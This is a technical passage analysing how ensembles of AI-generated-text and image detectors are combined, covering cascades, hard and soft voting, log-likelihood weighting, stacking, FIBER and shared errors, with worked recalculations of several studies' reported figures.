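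On the test files, the cascade had a precision of 0.716, a recall of 0.722, an F1 score of 0.719 and an accuracy of 0.718. It beat all seven detectors on precision, F1 and accuracy, while three of them had higher recall. The paper doesn't report the false-positive rate, but with equal numbers of human and AI files it follows from precision and recall:

false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision = 0.722 × 0.284 / 0.716 = 0.286

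The cascade thus flagged about 29% of the human files, or roughly 8,000 of 27,900, and missed about 7,750 AI files. Precision and recall were nearly equal because there were about as many false alarms as misses, and that balance depends on the mix of files as well as on the detector. If only 10% of the files had been AI-generated, recall would still be 72%, but precision would fall to 22%.

A flag from this cascade is weak evidence that any one file is AI-generated, with a likelihood ratio of 2.5. Part of that ratio may reflect the subject of the code, since web and application development made up 56% of the AI files and 26% of the human ones. The results also don't show that combining the detectors was necessary, because Wang and colleagues report no comparison with a single detector from the cascade adjusted to the same false-positive rate.

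### An ablation that contradicts the design

Wang and colleagues also ran an ablation, in which they removed one stage at a time to find out what each contributes.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cascade | 0.716 | 0.722 | 0.719 |
| Without stage 1 | about 0.506 | 0.997 | 0.669 |
| Without stage 2 | – | about 0.006 | 0.012 |

Without stage 2, the cascade flags only files with an HCR score above 0.9. Assuming that stage 1 flags few human files, its F1 score of 0.012 implies that it catches about 0.6% of the AI files, or roughly 170 of 27,900. According to the paper, stage 1 significantly reduces the computing load, but on these figures it would settle only about 0.3% of all files. It would therefore save almost no computation, though it also adds none, because stage 2 needs HCR's score anyway.

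The reported rise in recall from 0.722 to 0.997 without stage 1 is impossible for the cascade as described. Stage 1 flags any file with an HCR score above 0.9, and every other file gets the same weighted average and threshold whether stage 1 exists or not. Removing stage 1 can therefore remove flags but not add any. Since stage 1 catches 0.6% of AI files, recall without it should be between 0.716 and 0.722.

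By the same logic, removing stage 1 should leave the false-positive rate at 29% or lower it slightly, but the rate calculated from the reported figures is around 98%. That version flagged nearly every file it received, and its F1 score of 0.669 is almost the same as the 0.667 a program would get by flagging every file in a balanced set.

The contradiction remains even if stage 1 is read as an early-reject filter. Removing such a filter could raise recall, but if only files with an HCR score above 0.9 reached the later stages, the full cascade could catch at most 0.6% of the AI files, and it caught 72%.

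Wang and colleagues say only that the model becomes "overly sensitive" without the first filter. They mention no change to the weights or the threshold, so the discrepancy is unexplained. Either something else changed between the two runs or one of the reported results is wrong.

The researchers may have removed HCR from the weighted average as well as from stage 1. Suppose that HCR gives a file 0.1 and each of the other four detectors gives it 0.7. With HCR counted twice, the average is 0.50, which is below the 0.53 threshold, so the file passes as human. Without HCR, the average is 0.70 and the file is flagged. If HCR scores most files low and the others score most files high, dropping HCR without changing the threshold would produce the large number of flags in the ablation. This is a guess, but it would fit both the near-perfect recall and the collapse in precision.

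Wang and colleagues credit stage 1 with preventing false alarms on human code, but an early-accept stage cannot do that. If the full cascade's results and design description are correct, the weighted average alone catches at least 71.6% of the AI files and accounts for nearly all of the cascade's performance. The team plans to release the detector and the data, and a rerun with only the 0.9 rule switched off would test this.

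## Weighted voting and learned combination

The "at least k of n" rules give every detector the same influence and don't use how far each score was from its threshold. Weighted voting gives better detectors more influence. Averaging the scores preserves the difference between a score far from the threshold and one close to it.

### Averaging scores instead of counting votes

Hard voting counts yes-or-no verdicts, while soft voting averages the scores behind them. Suppose three detectors put the probability that a text is AI-generated at 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, hard voting passes the text by two votes to one, but soft voting flags it because the average is 0.62. With scores of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, hard voting flags the text and soft voting passes it.

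Reducing scores to verdicts throws away information. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987) gives an example with four independent sensors, each with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Requiring at least two sensors to report a detection gives a recall of 99.95% and a false-positive rate of 1.4%. Adding the sensors' raw readings, which follow normal distributions in this example, gives a slightly higher recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

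Detectors' raw scores rarely share a scale. Fast-DetectGPT's scores cover a wider range than those of Binoculars, so they would dominate a plain sum. Binoculars also gives AI text lower scores than human text, so adding its scores would push the total in the wrong direction.

Özdaş and Osmanoğlu (2026), in *DWT-Fusion*, put scores on a common scale with the help of a calibration set, a sample of texts whose origin they know. They first reverse the sign of any score that is lower on average for AI text. They then subtract the score's mean in the calibration set, divide by its standard deviation, and squeeze the result into the range from 0 to 1:

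z = (score − mean) / standard deviation
p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The ensemble's score is a weighted average of these values:

ensemble score = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Equal weights make this ordinary soft voting. Replacing each p with a verdict of 0 or 1 gives weighted hard voting.

Although p lies between 0 and 1, it isn't the probability that a text is AI-generated. A text with an average score always gets 0.5, even if nearly all the calibration texts were human. Platt scaling avoids this by setting p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + c)) and choosing the a and c that make p best match the known labels. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf, 2025) uses Platt scaling to convert one detector's score into a probability before averaging it with two others.

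### The best weights for independent detectors

Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the best rule for combining yes-or-no decisions from conditionally independent detectors with known error rates. The rule follows from the odds formula for a single flag.

Just as a flag multiplies the odds that an item is AI-generated by r / f, the ratio of recall to false-positive rate, the absence of a flag multiplies them by (1 − r) / (1 − f), which is below 1 for any useful detector. Conditional independence allows the factors from all the detectors to be multiplied together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, to which each detector contributes

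log(r / f) if it flags the item
log((1 − r) / (1 − f)) if it doesn't

At prevalence p, the ensemble makes the fewest errors by flagging items whose sum is above log((1 − p) / p). If a false flag is ten times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises by log 10.

If all the detectors have the same error rates, the sum depends only on how many of them flag the item, so the best rule is to flag it when at least k of the n detectors do. Thomopoulos and colleagues also prove that, at the false-positive rate of a single detector, two such detectors can't achieve higher recall than one, but three can.

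Detectors with high precision and low recall benefit most from separate weights for a flag and for no flag. Such a detector almost never flags human work, so its flag is strong evidence of AI and should count heavily. But it also misses most AI content, so the absence of a flag is hardly evidence of human work and should barely count.

### A worked example with three image classifiers

Ali ran three open classifiers on 2,000 AI images and 2,000 photographs, and the results show how large this difference can be. The table uses natural logarithms.

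| Classifier | Recall | False-positive rate | Value of a flag | Value of no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 85.0% | 16.8% | +1.6 | −1.7 |
| Classifier B | 79.1% | 5.5% | +2.7 | −1.5 |
| Community Forensics | 7.5% | 0.05% | +5.0 | −0.1 |

If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, adding the values for a given set of detector answers gives the prevalence above which the ensemble should flag an image with those answers.

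| Classifiers that flag the image | Sum | Flag if prevalence is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.3 | 96% |
| A only | +0.04 | 49% |
| B only | +0.9 | 29% |
| Community Forensics only | +1.8 | 14% |
| A and B | +4.2 | 1.5% |
| A and Community Forensics | +5.1 | 0.6% |
| B and Community Forensics | +6.0 | 0.3% |
| All three | +9.3 | 0.01% |

At 50% prevalence the threshold is zero, so one flag is enough and the best rule is "any". At 5% prevalence the threshold is 2.9, so the best rule is "at least two". At 20% prevalence, the best rule depends on which classifiers flag the image as well as how many. It flags an image if Community Forensics does, or if A and B both do.

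Ali's measured results match the first two choices. For every 10,000 images at 50% prevalence, "any" would make about 1,250 errors and "at least two" about 1,610. At 5% prevalence, "any" would make about 1,990 errors and "at least two" about 310.

When A alone flags an image, the lack of a flag from B almost cancels A's flag, leaving a sum of +0.04. Ali's counts imply that A alone flagged between 312 and 330 of the AI images and 303 or 304 of the photographs, so a flag from A alone barely helps to tell the two apart.

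The sum for A and B together is too high because the two classifiers aren't fully independent. A sum of +4.2 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 67, but the measured ratio is about 38. At 2% prevalence, the formula would therefore flag an image that is more likely to be a photograph than AI-generated.

The value of +5.0 for Community Forensics is based on a single false positive. The 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 0.001% to 0.28%, so the true value of its flag could be from about 3.3 to 8.7. If it had flagged no photographs, the formula would have given its flag infinite weight, enough to outweigh any number of other detectors. A common remedy is to add half an item to each of the four counts of correct and incorrect verdicts, which would give a value of 5.7 in that case.

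Many users don't know their detectors' error rates. *Adaptive decision fusion for unequiprobable sources* describes these rates as "not readily available in practice" and proposes estimating them by treating the ensemble's own verdicts as correct. This requires no labelled items, but any mistake shared by most of the detectors would count as correct.

### The trouble with a single weight

In ordinary weighted voting, each detector has one weight, which it adds to an item's score if it flags the item and subtracts if it doesn't. The ensemble flags the item if the score is above zero, which means that the detectors that flagged it have more than half the total weight.

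A single weight can't match both of the values for Community Forensics, +5.0 when it flags an image and −0.1 when it doesn't. With a weight of 5, an unflagged image would count as strong evidence of a photograph, even though the detector misses more than nine in ten AI images. With a weight of 0.1, its rare but valuable flags would have almost no effect.

A natural compromise is to weight each detector by half the distance between its two values, which gives 1.7 for A, 2.1 for B and 2.5 for Community Forensics. Any two of these weights add up to more than the third, so the rule becomes "at least two" at every prevalence. At 50% prevalence, that rule would catch 69.5% of the AI images, while the best rule catches 95.7%.

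Moving the threshold fixes this without changing the weights. If a flag is worth a and no flag is worth −b, the detector's contribution is

(a − b) / 2 + (a + b) / 2 for a flag
(a − b) / 2 − (a + b) / 2 for no flag

The first term is the same in both cases, so it can become part of the threshold, leaving a symmetric weight of (a + b) / 2. For Ali's classifiers, the first terms add up to 3.0. At 50% prevalence, the ensemble should therefore flag an image once the classifiers flagging it hold just over 26% of the total weight. Requiring half the weight is correct only at a prevalence of about 5%.

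This adjustment assumes that every detector gives an answer. If a text is too short for one of them, that detector can be left out of the sum of log likelihood ratios, but a threshold that includes the detector's constant term needs to change.

The cascade Wang and colleagues built for GitHub code has a similar weakness, because its most precise detector gets double weight in the average even when that detector's score is low.

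### Learning weights from data

Stacking trains a second model to combine the detectors' outputs. A common choice is logistic regression:

probability of AI = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ))

Here s is a detector's score, or +1 for a flag and −1 for no flag. Training chooses the weights and the intercept b to give the correct labels high probabilities. If the detectors are conditionally independent, then with enough training data the fitted weights for +1 and −1 votes approach the half-distances in the example above, and the intercept approaches the sum of the constant terms plus the log odds of AI in the training set.

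The intercept therefore depends on the training set's prevalence. An ensemble trained on equal numbers of human and AI items but used at 5% AI prevalence needs 2.9 subtracted from its intercept, or its probabilities will be much too high.

Stacking can also reduce double counting. Adding the log likelihood ratios of two nearly identical detectors counts the same evidence twice, but logistic regression can split the weight between them. Logistic regression can't capture every kind of dependence. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends Chair and Varshney's rule to correlated detectors by using correlations within every pair, trio and larger group. With 14 detectors, this requires 16,369 correlations for human items and as many for AI items, far too many to estimate reliably from most samples. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*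 (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) describes the optimal design for dependent sensors as generally intractable.

The stacking model should learn from items that the base detectors weren't trained on. A detector that has memorised its training examples looks almost perfect on them, so the model would give it too much weight.

### Fourteen text detectors and their votes

Li and colleagues compared majority voting and weighted voting with their own method, FIBER, on 16,000 human and 16,000 AI texts. The ensembles used 14 detectors, of which 11 were statistical methods and three were classifiers built on RoBERTa. The researchers fitted each method on four-fifths of the texts and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every text had been tested. Their weighted voting fits a logistic regression to the detectors' +1 and −1 votes, with a free intercept and no negative weights.

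| Method | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 0.695 | 0.371 | 0.16 | 0.604 | 0.484 |
| Weighted voting | 0.797 | 0.262 | 0.07 | 0.597 | 0.394 |
| FIBER | 0.642 | 0.542 | 0.30 | 0.620 | 0.587 |
| DetectGPT alone | 0.614 | 0.632 | 0.40 | 0.618 | 0.623 |

Majority voting had low recall because 11 of the 14 detectors caught fewer than half of the AI texts. On average, an AI text received 5.5 flags and a human text 3.5, but a majority required eight. Requiring only five would have raised recall but also caused more false alarms.

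Weighted voting had the highest precision but missed almost three-quarters of the AI texts. The symmetric weights don't explain the low recall, because the free intercept can absorb the difference in value between a flag and no flag. The final threshold, which Li and colleagues describe only as "prespecified", may explain it. Of the texts that weighted voting did not flag, 44% were AI-generated. If the threshold was 0.5, many of these unflagged texts probably had fitted probabilities just below it, and a slightly lower threshold could have caught many more AI texts.

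Even a flag from the weighted vote is weak evidence on this benchmark. The vote's likelihood ratio is 3.9, so if 10% of texts were AI-generated, only about 30% of its flags would be correct.

DetectGPT had the highest F1 score of any method in the comparison, at 0.623, but a program that flagged every text would score 0.667.

### How FIBER combines a score with votes

FIBER keeps Fast-DetectGPT's score and combines it with verdicts from the other 13 detectors. It adds three terms to get the log odds that a text is AI-generated:

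log odds = log(π / (1 − π)) + log(g₁(s) / g₀(s)) + log(h₁(D) / h₀(D))

The first term uses π, the share of AI texts in the training data. In the second, s is the Fast-DetectGPT score, and g₁ and g₀ are normal curves fitted to the scores of AI and human texts. In the third, D is the pattern of the other 13 verdicts, and h₁ and h₀ are the probabilities of that pattern for AI and human texts.

To estimate h₁ and h₀, Li and colleagues borrow item response theory from educational testing, treating the detectors as students and the texts as exam questions. The probability that a detector classifies a text correctly is

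1 / (1 + e^−α·(θ − β))

where θ describes the detector's ability, β the text's difficulty, and α how strongly ability affects the result on that text. Each is a list of five numbers, since a detector can be good at one kind of text and poor at another.

The α and β of a new text can't be estimated, because nobody knows which detectors classified it correctly. FIBER therefore draws 2,000 pairs of α and β from the distribution it found among AI training texts, calculates the probability of the observed verdicts for each pair, and averages these probabilities to get h₁. It does the same with the human training texts to get h₀. Averaging over the pairs allows for texts that many detectors misclassify at once, so the 13 verdicts don't have to be conditionally independent.

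FIBER still assumes that Fast-DetectGPT's score is conditionally independent of the other verdicts. This assumption is doubtful here because several of the other detectors also measure the text's predictability, using the same language model.

FIBER achieved a better balance between precision and recall than either form of voting, partly because Li and colleagues chose its threshold to maximise the gap between recall and the false-positive rate in the training data. But its accuracy was only 0.2 percentage points higher than DetectGPT's, or about 64 more correct verdicts out of 32,000, which could easily be due to chance.

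A version without DetectGPT and two other slow detectors had an accuracy of 0.619, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on running all 14 detectors. It is less clear whether item response theory helps. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't isolated its contribution. A useful comparison would be an ensemble that adds the log likelihood ratios of the same verdicts.

### Comparing the ensembles with single detectors

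A fairer comparison for each ensemble is a mixture that chooses at random between single detectors and has the same false-positive rate, as the ROC convex hull allows. The last column below gives the recall of the best such mixture, calculated from the operating points that Li and colleagues reported for the individual detectors.

| Ensemble | False-positive rate | Recall | Recall of random mixture |
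|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted voting | 7% | 26% | 16% |
| Majority voting | 16% | 37% | 36% |
| FIBER | 30% | 54% | 54% |

Only weighted voting clearly beat a suitable random choice between DetectGPT and Likelihood, even though it had the lowest accuracy and F1 score of the three methods. FIBER's more balanced results were no better than that random choice.

A single detector with a new threshold might do better than these mixtures. In *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the same 14 detectors on the same texts, choosing each threshold on the full benchmark. LogRank, a version of Rank that averages the logarithms of the ranks, had an accuracy of 0.656, higher than any of the ensembles. Its recall works out to about 81%, up from 42% in the study by Li and colleagues, but its false-positive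 rate also rose, from 21% to about 50%.

Choosing the threshold on the test texts should give LogRank only a tiny advantage, because there are 32,000 texts. Li and colleagues also set detector thresholds from labelled data, so the gap between LogRank's two accuracy figures, 0.601 and 0.656, is hard to explain.

The figures for DetectGPT are also inconsistent. Zhao and colleagues report an AUC of 0.742, well above FIBER's 0.664. With that AUC, some threshold must give an accuracy of at least 0.641 on a balanced set, but they report 0.625 at the supposedly best threshold. If the AUC is correct, DetectGPT alone could be more accurate than FIBER.

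Learning separate weights for each kind of text helped more than FIBER's extra modelling. When Li and colleagues fitted the methods separately for scientific abstracts, stories, news and reviews, weighted voting's average accuracy rose from 0.597 to 0.651, compared with 0.642 for FIBER. But Rank alone beat every ensemble on the abstracts, with an accuracy of 0.795, and DetectGPT alone beat them all on the stories, with 0.722. For someone who checks only one kind of text, finding the best detector for it may be more useful than weighting 14 detectors.

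### Tuned weights and equal weights

Kristanto and colleagues combined three detectors that use different evidence: a RoBERTa classifier, a score similar to DetectGPT's, and a classifier that uses five measures of style, such as variety of vocabulary and variation in sentence length. They required the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, tried all 231 combinations in steps of 0.05, and kept the one with the highest F1 score on 5,000 validation texts. The best weights were about 0.55 for RoBERTa, 0.30 for the DetectGPT-like score and 0.15 for style.

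With these weights, RoBERTa alone can flag a text that it scores above about 0.91, but the other two detectors can't flag a text that RoBERTa scores at zero.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa alone | 89.2% | 88.4% | 90.1% | 0.945 |
| Equal weights | 92.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% | 0.967 |
| Tuned weights | 94.2% | 95.4% | 93.1% | 0.978 |

Averaging with equal weights added 3.3 percentage points to RoBERTa's accuracy, and tuning the weights by grid search added another 1.7. Kristanto and colleagues also tried stacking with logistic regression, but it had no consistent advantage over the grid search and sometimes overfitted the validation set.

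The gain from tuning is uncertain because the paper's results are inconsistent. The tuned ensemble caught 91.6% of GPT-4 texts, 90.9% of Claude 3 Opus texts and 87.3% of AI texts that another program had paraphrased. Weighted by the number of texts from each source, these figures give a recall of 90.6%, below the reported 93.1%. The paper also reports a false-positive rate of 5.8% on scientific articles. All the human texts in the test set are scientific articles, so this rate should match the 4.5% implied by the reported precision and recall. With a recall of 90.6% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%, accuracy would be 92.4%, about the same as the reported figure for equal weights. The ensemble probably still beats RoBERTa, because RoBERTa's results for each source also imply a lower accuracy than its reported overall figure.

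In *LuxVeri at GenAI Detection Task 1*, Mobin and Islam (2025) found that the choice of weights had a larger effect. They combined three classifiers for a competition on detecting AI-generated English text and measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the human and AI classes.

| Method | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Majority voting | 0.685 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.715 |
| Weights based on accuracy | 0.725 |
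| Single RoBERTa baseline | 0.734 |
| Weights based on perplexity | 0.746 |

Three of the four ensembles did worse than the competition organisers' baseline, a single RoBERTa classifier. The best ensemble gave more weight to classifiers with low perplexity, which assigned high probabilities to the correct labels. The paper describes calculating this perplexity from the true labels of "test samples". If that means the final test set, the ensemble had an unfair advantage.

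Özdaş and Osmanoğlu compared equal and tuned weights on three datasets of about 48,000, 163,000 and 437,000 texts. Their base detectors treat the probabilities of successive tokens as a signal and use wavelets, short waves of different widths, to measure how strongly that signal fluctuates at several scales. Combining four language models, five types of wavelet and three ways of summarising the fluctuations gives 60 base detectors. The tuned weights depend on each detector's performance on 30% of the texts, and the results below come from the other 70%.

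| Dataset | AUC: best wavelet detector | AUC: equal-weight hard voting | AUC: tuned hard voting | Best F1: equal weights | Best F1: tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.972 | 0.972 |
| M4 | 0.819 | 0.846 | 0.848 | 0.775 | 0.762 |
| MAGE | 0.714 | 0.731 | 0.747 | 0.612 | 0.611 |

Tuned weights gave the highest AUC on all three datasets, but equal weights gave the highest F1, by a negligible margin on HC3 and MAGE. The weighting rules may explain why tuning made so little difference. One sets weights according to AUC, so detectors with AUCs of 0.65 and 0.70 have almost the same influence. Özdaş and Osmanoğlu also reported the best voting configuration for each dataset after seeing the test results, so small differences between the methods mean little.

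On MAGE, voting improved the AUC, but the ensemble was still not useful at strict thresholds. At a false-positive rate of 1%, tuned hard voting caught 1.1% of the AI texts, barely more than the 1% that random flagging would catch. Average entropy was the best method at that rate, with a recall of 2.3%.

### Why the benchmarks differ in difficulty

Kristanto and colleagues' accuracy of 94.2% and FIBER's 62.0% say little about which method is better, because the test texts are so different.

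Li and colleagues used a benchmark that pairs each AI text with a human text on the same subject. Zhao and colleagues explain that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B each received the first 30 words of a human text and continued it. About a third of the texts have 150 words or fewer, which gives detectors little text to analyze. Many of the statistical detectors measured predictability with GPT-Neo-2.7B, a much older and smaller language model. The three RoBERTa classifiers were not trained on texts from the newer models.

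The texts in Kristanto and colleagues' test set are longer, averaging about 600 words, and the AI texts come mostly from older generators. The human texts are passages from scientific papers, while the prompts for the AI texts asked for essays, explanations, short answers and stories. The RoBERTa classifier was also trained on scientific abstracts labelled as human. It could therefore classify some texts correctly by recognising scientific writing, without learning much about how AI text differs from human text on the same subject.

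In Özdaş and Osmanoğlu's tests, the choice of dataset affected AUC far more than tuning the weights did. Their tuned hard voting had an AUC of 0.99 on HC3, which contains answers by people and ChatGPT, but 0.75 on MAGE, which covers many generators and subjects. Tuning the weights added at most 0.016 to the AUC of equal-weight hard voting.

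## When detectors make the same mistakes

Many formulas for agreement rules and weighted voting assume that detectors are conditionally independent. If they are not, they make errors on the same items more often than they would by chance, and a second detector's flag is weaker evidence than the formulas imply.

### The formula for shared errors

Let two detectors have false-positive rates f₁ and f₂, and let φ be the correlation between their flags on human-made items. It is 0 if the flags are independent and 1 if the detectors always flag the same items. The chance that both flag a human-made item is

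P(both flag) = f₁f₂ + φ √(f₁(1 − f₁) f₂(1 − f₂))

The first term is the overlap expected if the detectors are independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If two independent detectors each flag 5% of human work, both would flag 0.25% of it. At a correlation of 0.3, both would flag 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475, or about 1.7%, nearly seven times as much.

The same formula gives the chance that both detectors miss an AI item if miss rates replace the false-positive rates. Correlation therefore raises the false-positive rate of the "all" rule and the miss rate of the "any" rule. It lowers the miss rate of "all" and the false-positive rate of "any", which falls from 9.8% to 8.3% in the 5% example.

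Suppose both detectors also have a recall of 80%, with the same correlation of 0.3 on AI items. One flag has a likelihood ratio of 16. Two flags would have a ratio of 256 if the detectors were independent, but the correlation reduces it to 41. At 10% prevalence, precision is 64% after one flag and 82% after two, compared with 97% after two independent flags.

When errors are rare, even a small correlation between detectors' errors can greatly increase how often they make the same mistake. If two detectors each have a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, both will flag 0.01% of human work. A correlation of 0.05 raises this to 0.06%. This is why a modest overlap in errors among Ali's image classifiers nearly doubled the false-positive rate of the "at least two" rule.

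The correlation, φ, also can't reach 1 when two detectors flag text at different rates. If one detector flags 1% of human work and another flags 10%, φ can't exceed 0.30, even if the second flags everything the first does. The number of items both detectors flag is therefore worth reporting alongside φ.

### Overlap on 1.77 million web pages

Visokay and colleagues measured shared errors as part of their study of AI text on the web. They sampled pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. For each snapshot, they sorted domains into six groups by how well connected they were, drew about 20,000 domains across the groups, and picked pages at random within each domain. They kept the 5.1 million pages that had at least 500 characters of main text. Open Pangram scored every page, and Binoculars scored the English pages, including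 those that also contained another language.

The researchers measured false positives on the 30 snapshots from before January 2022, when the web contained very little AI text, and counted every flag as an error. In a random subsample of these pages, open Pangram flagged 1,593. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged none of those, which supports treating the flags as errors.

On 1.77 million English pages from this period, open Pangram and Binoculars shared 5,278 false positives, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent (correlation −0.002). Open Pangram flagged about 10% of the pages and Binoculars about 3%, so requiring both to agree would cut the false-positive rate to 0.3%, as the product formula predicts.

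The detectors may appear independent partly because they tend to make mistakes on pages of different lengths. On English-only pages, open Pangram wrongly flagged 3.7% of the shortest pages and 5.9% of the longest, while Binoculars flagged 6.9% of the shortest and 1.3% of the longest. If the detectors were independent within each of the study's three length bands, they would share about 1,500 false positives on these pages, compared with about 1,800 predicted by a calculation that ignores length. A correlation of zero across all pages could therefore hide a small positive correlation among pages of similar length, so someone who checks only short texts should measure the overlap on short texts.

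Open Pangram and Binoculars missed the same AI texts more often than chance would predict. Visokay and colleagues tested both on 2,891 AI texts from RAID, a benchmark that covers many generators, mostly from around 2023. Open Pangram caught 72.0% and Binoculars 72.7%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 7.6% of the texts, and an "any" rule, which flags a text if either detector does, would have caught about 92%. But their misses had a correlation of 0.27, so both missed 13% and the rule caught 87%.

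The published counts also give the joint recall of each detector with Pangram 4, which caught about 87% of the texts by itself.

| Pair under an "any" rule | Correlation on AI text | Recall if independent | Actual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Pangram + Binoculars | 0.27 | 92.4% | 86.9% |
| Pangram 4 + Binoculars | 0.24 | 96.5% | 93.0% |
| Pangram 4 + open Pangram | 0.43 | 96.5% | 90.0% |

Open Pangram and Binoculars have almost the same recall, but Binoculars catches about 165 AI texts that Pangram 4 misses, while open Pangram catches only about 78. The two Pangram detectors come from the same developer and may share training data or methods. Visokay and colleagues left Pangram 4 out of their estimate of AI text on the web because treating it as an independent detector would have counted the same evidence twice.

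A correlation measured on one benchmark may not hold on another. For open Pangram and Binoculars, the correlation was 0.18 on texts people wrote with a language model's help and 0.48 on the English AI texts in a multilingual benchmark.

### Why detectors share errors

Detectors trained on the same data can do badly on the same kinds of text. *LLMTrace* (Tolstykh, Tsybina et al., 2025) describes two detectors trained on the same English and Russian texts to find AI-written passages in documents written by both people and AI. One was built on Mistral-7B and the other on mmBERT, a much smaller model. Both did badly on passages from generators with at most 8 billion parameters, which were rare in the training data. Their F1 scores on these passages were 0.48 and 0.45, compared with 0.83 and 0.86 on passages from leading commercial models. The two lower scores are uncertain because they come from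 only 32 texts.

The detectors still made different errors because their designs differed. Across 28 generators, the rank correlation between their F1 scores was only 0.40. On passages by GigaChat, a Russian language model, the Mistral detector scored 0.89 and the mmBERT detector 0.47. Using a different architecture can therefore reduce the overlap in errors, even without new training data.

Classifiers trained on different data can also make the same mistakes when the AI text changes. Nakajima and Mizuno's classifier and Pangram both missed most rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, a model that was new to the classifier. Karr and colleagues found that AI text disguised to avoid detection nearly always escaped both Pangram and GPTZero.

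Statistical detectors share errors because they all measure how predictable a text is. Several of them are likely to falsely flag a person who writes predictably, as happened with the TOEFL essays that all seven detectors misclassified. Adding an eighth detector that measures predictability would do little to protect such a writer.

Shared components have a similar effect. In the image ensemble Singh and colleagues tested, three of the five scores come from versions of one detector, AIDE, trained on different images. Two of these versions disagreed on 14% of the images, the lowest figure for any pair. Independent detectors with the same error rates would have disagreed on 28%. On the generated faces, the correlation between the two versions' flags works out to a little over 0.5. Removing both versions from an ensemble refitted to these images left its AUC unchanged.

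The three AIDE versions also prepare images in the same way, so an image that breaks this step leaves all of them without a score. When Singh and colleagues submitted a single-pixel image, four of the five detectors returned no score. The fifth gave a probability of 0.019 that the image was AI-generated, but the ensemble's output was 0.9985. Its combining model had never been trained on missing scores and treated them as strong evidence of AI generation. Requiring scores from at least two different architectures would have prevented this verdict.

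Short texts can cause shared errors because they give every detector less evidence. But length explains almost none of the overlap on RAID. When Visokay and colleagues compared texts of similar length, the correlation between open Pangram and Binoculars fell only from 0.27 to 0.26.

Website templates may also cause shared mistakes. Open Pangram's false positives clustered on particular websites, which suggests that repeated page elements triggered many of them. If a second detector reacts to the same elements, both can wrongly flag pages across a whole site. A test set with hundreds of pages from a few sites would then give a poor estimate of how often the detectors share false positives on other sites.

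### How much disagreement an ensemble needs

Detectors have to disagree for a majority vote to correct any of their errors, but disagreement alone isn't enough. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, relate the benefit of voting to two quantities. One is the members' average error rate. The other is the disagreement rate, the chance that two members drawn at random give different answers, where the same member can be drawn twice. They define

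gain = (average error rate − majority's error rate) / average error rate
ratio = disagreement rate / average error rate

For a choice between two classes, such as human and AI, they prove that

ratio − 1 ≤ gain ≤ ratio

The proof requires a condition called competence. Let W be the share of members that get an item wrong. For every t from 0 to ½, the share of items with t ≤ W < ½ must be at least as large as the share with ½ ≤ W ≤ 1 − t. Roughly, when the vote is close, the majority must be right at least as often as it is wrong. A competent ensemble's error rate is never higher than the average error rate of its members.

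Voting can increase the error rate when the detectors don't meet the competence condition. Suppose that three detectors are each wrong on 20% of items, and that whenever any of them is wrong, exactly two are. The majority vote is then wrong on 30% of items. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) points out that ties also break the condition, so an ensemble with an even number of detectors needs a fixed rule for resolving them.

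Theisen and colleagues' result compares the vote with the average member, which can be much weaker than the best one. Ali's three image classifiers had an average error rate of 25% on the balanced test set, and their majority vote's was 16%, or 36% lower. The ensemble also meets the competence condition. But classifier B alone had an error rate of only 13%.

Language models answering exam questions can also make the same mistakes as one another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so their shared error could outvote the correct answer.

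The theorem can also be applied to human work alone, where every error is a false positive. In a large ensemble whose members all have false-positive rate f and pairwise correlation φ,

ratio = 2(1 − f)(1 − φ)

At a false-positive rate of 5%, independent detectors have a ratio of 1.9, so a competent majority vote removes at least 90% of the average member's false positives. With a correlation of 0.3, the ratio falls to 1.33 and the guaranteed reduction falls to 33%. Above a correlation of about 0.47, the ratio is below 1, and the theorem guarantees only that the vote is no worse than the average member.

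Theisen and colleagues took 25 versions of the language model BERT, each pretrained from a different random starting point, and trained them further on seven language tasks. The ratio was below 1 on every task, and voting helped little. Many AI-text detectors are also language models with further training, so combining several trained copies of the same detector will probably help less than adding one that uses a different signal.

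### A limit on every text-only detector

Even a perfectly chosen set of detectors can't separate texts that people and AI are equally likely to write. The total variation distance measures how much room there is to separate two sources of text. For sources P and Q, it is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any set of texts:

TV(P, Q) = max over all sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

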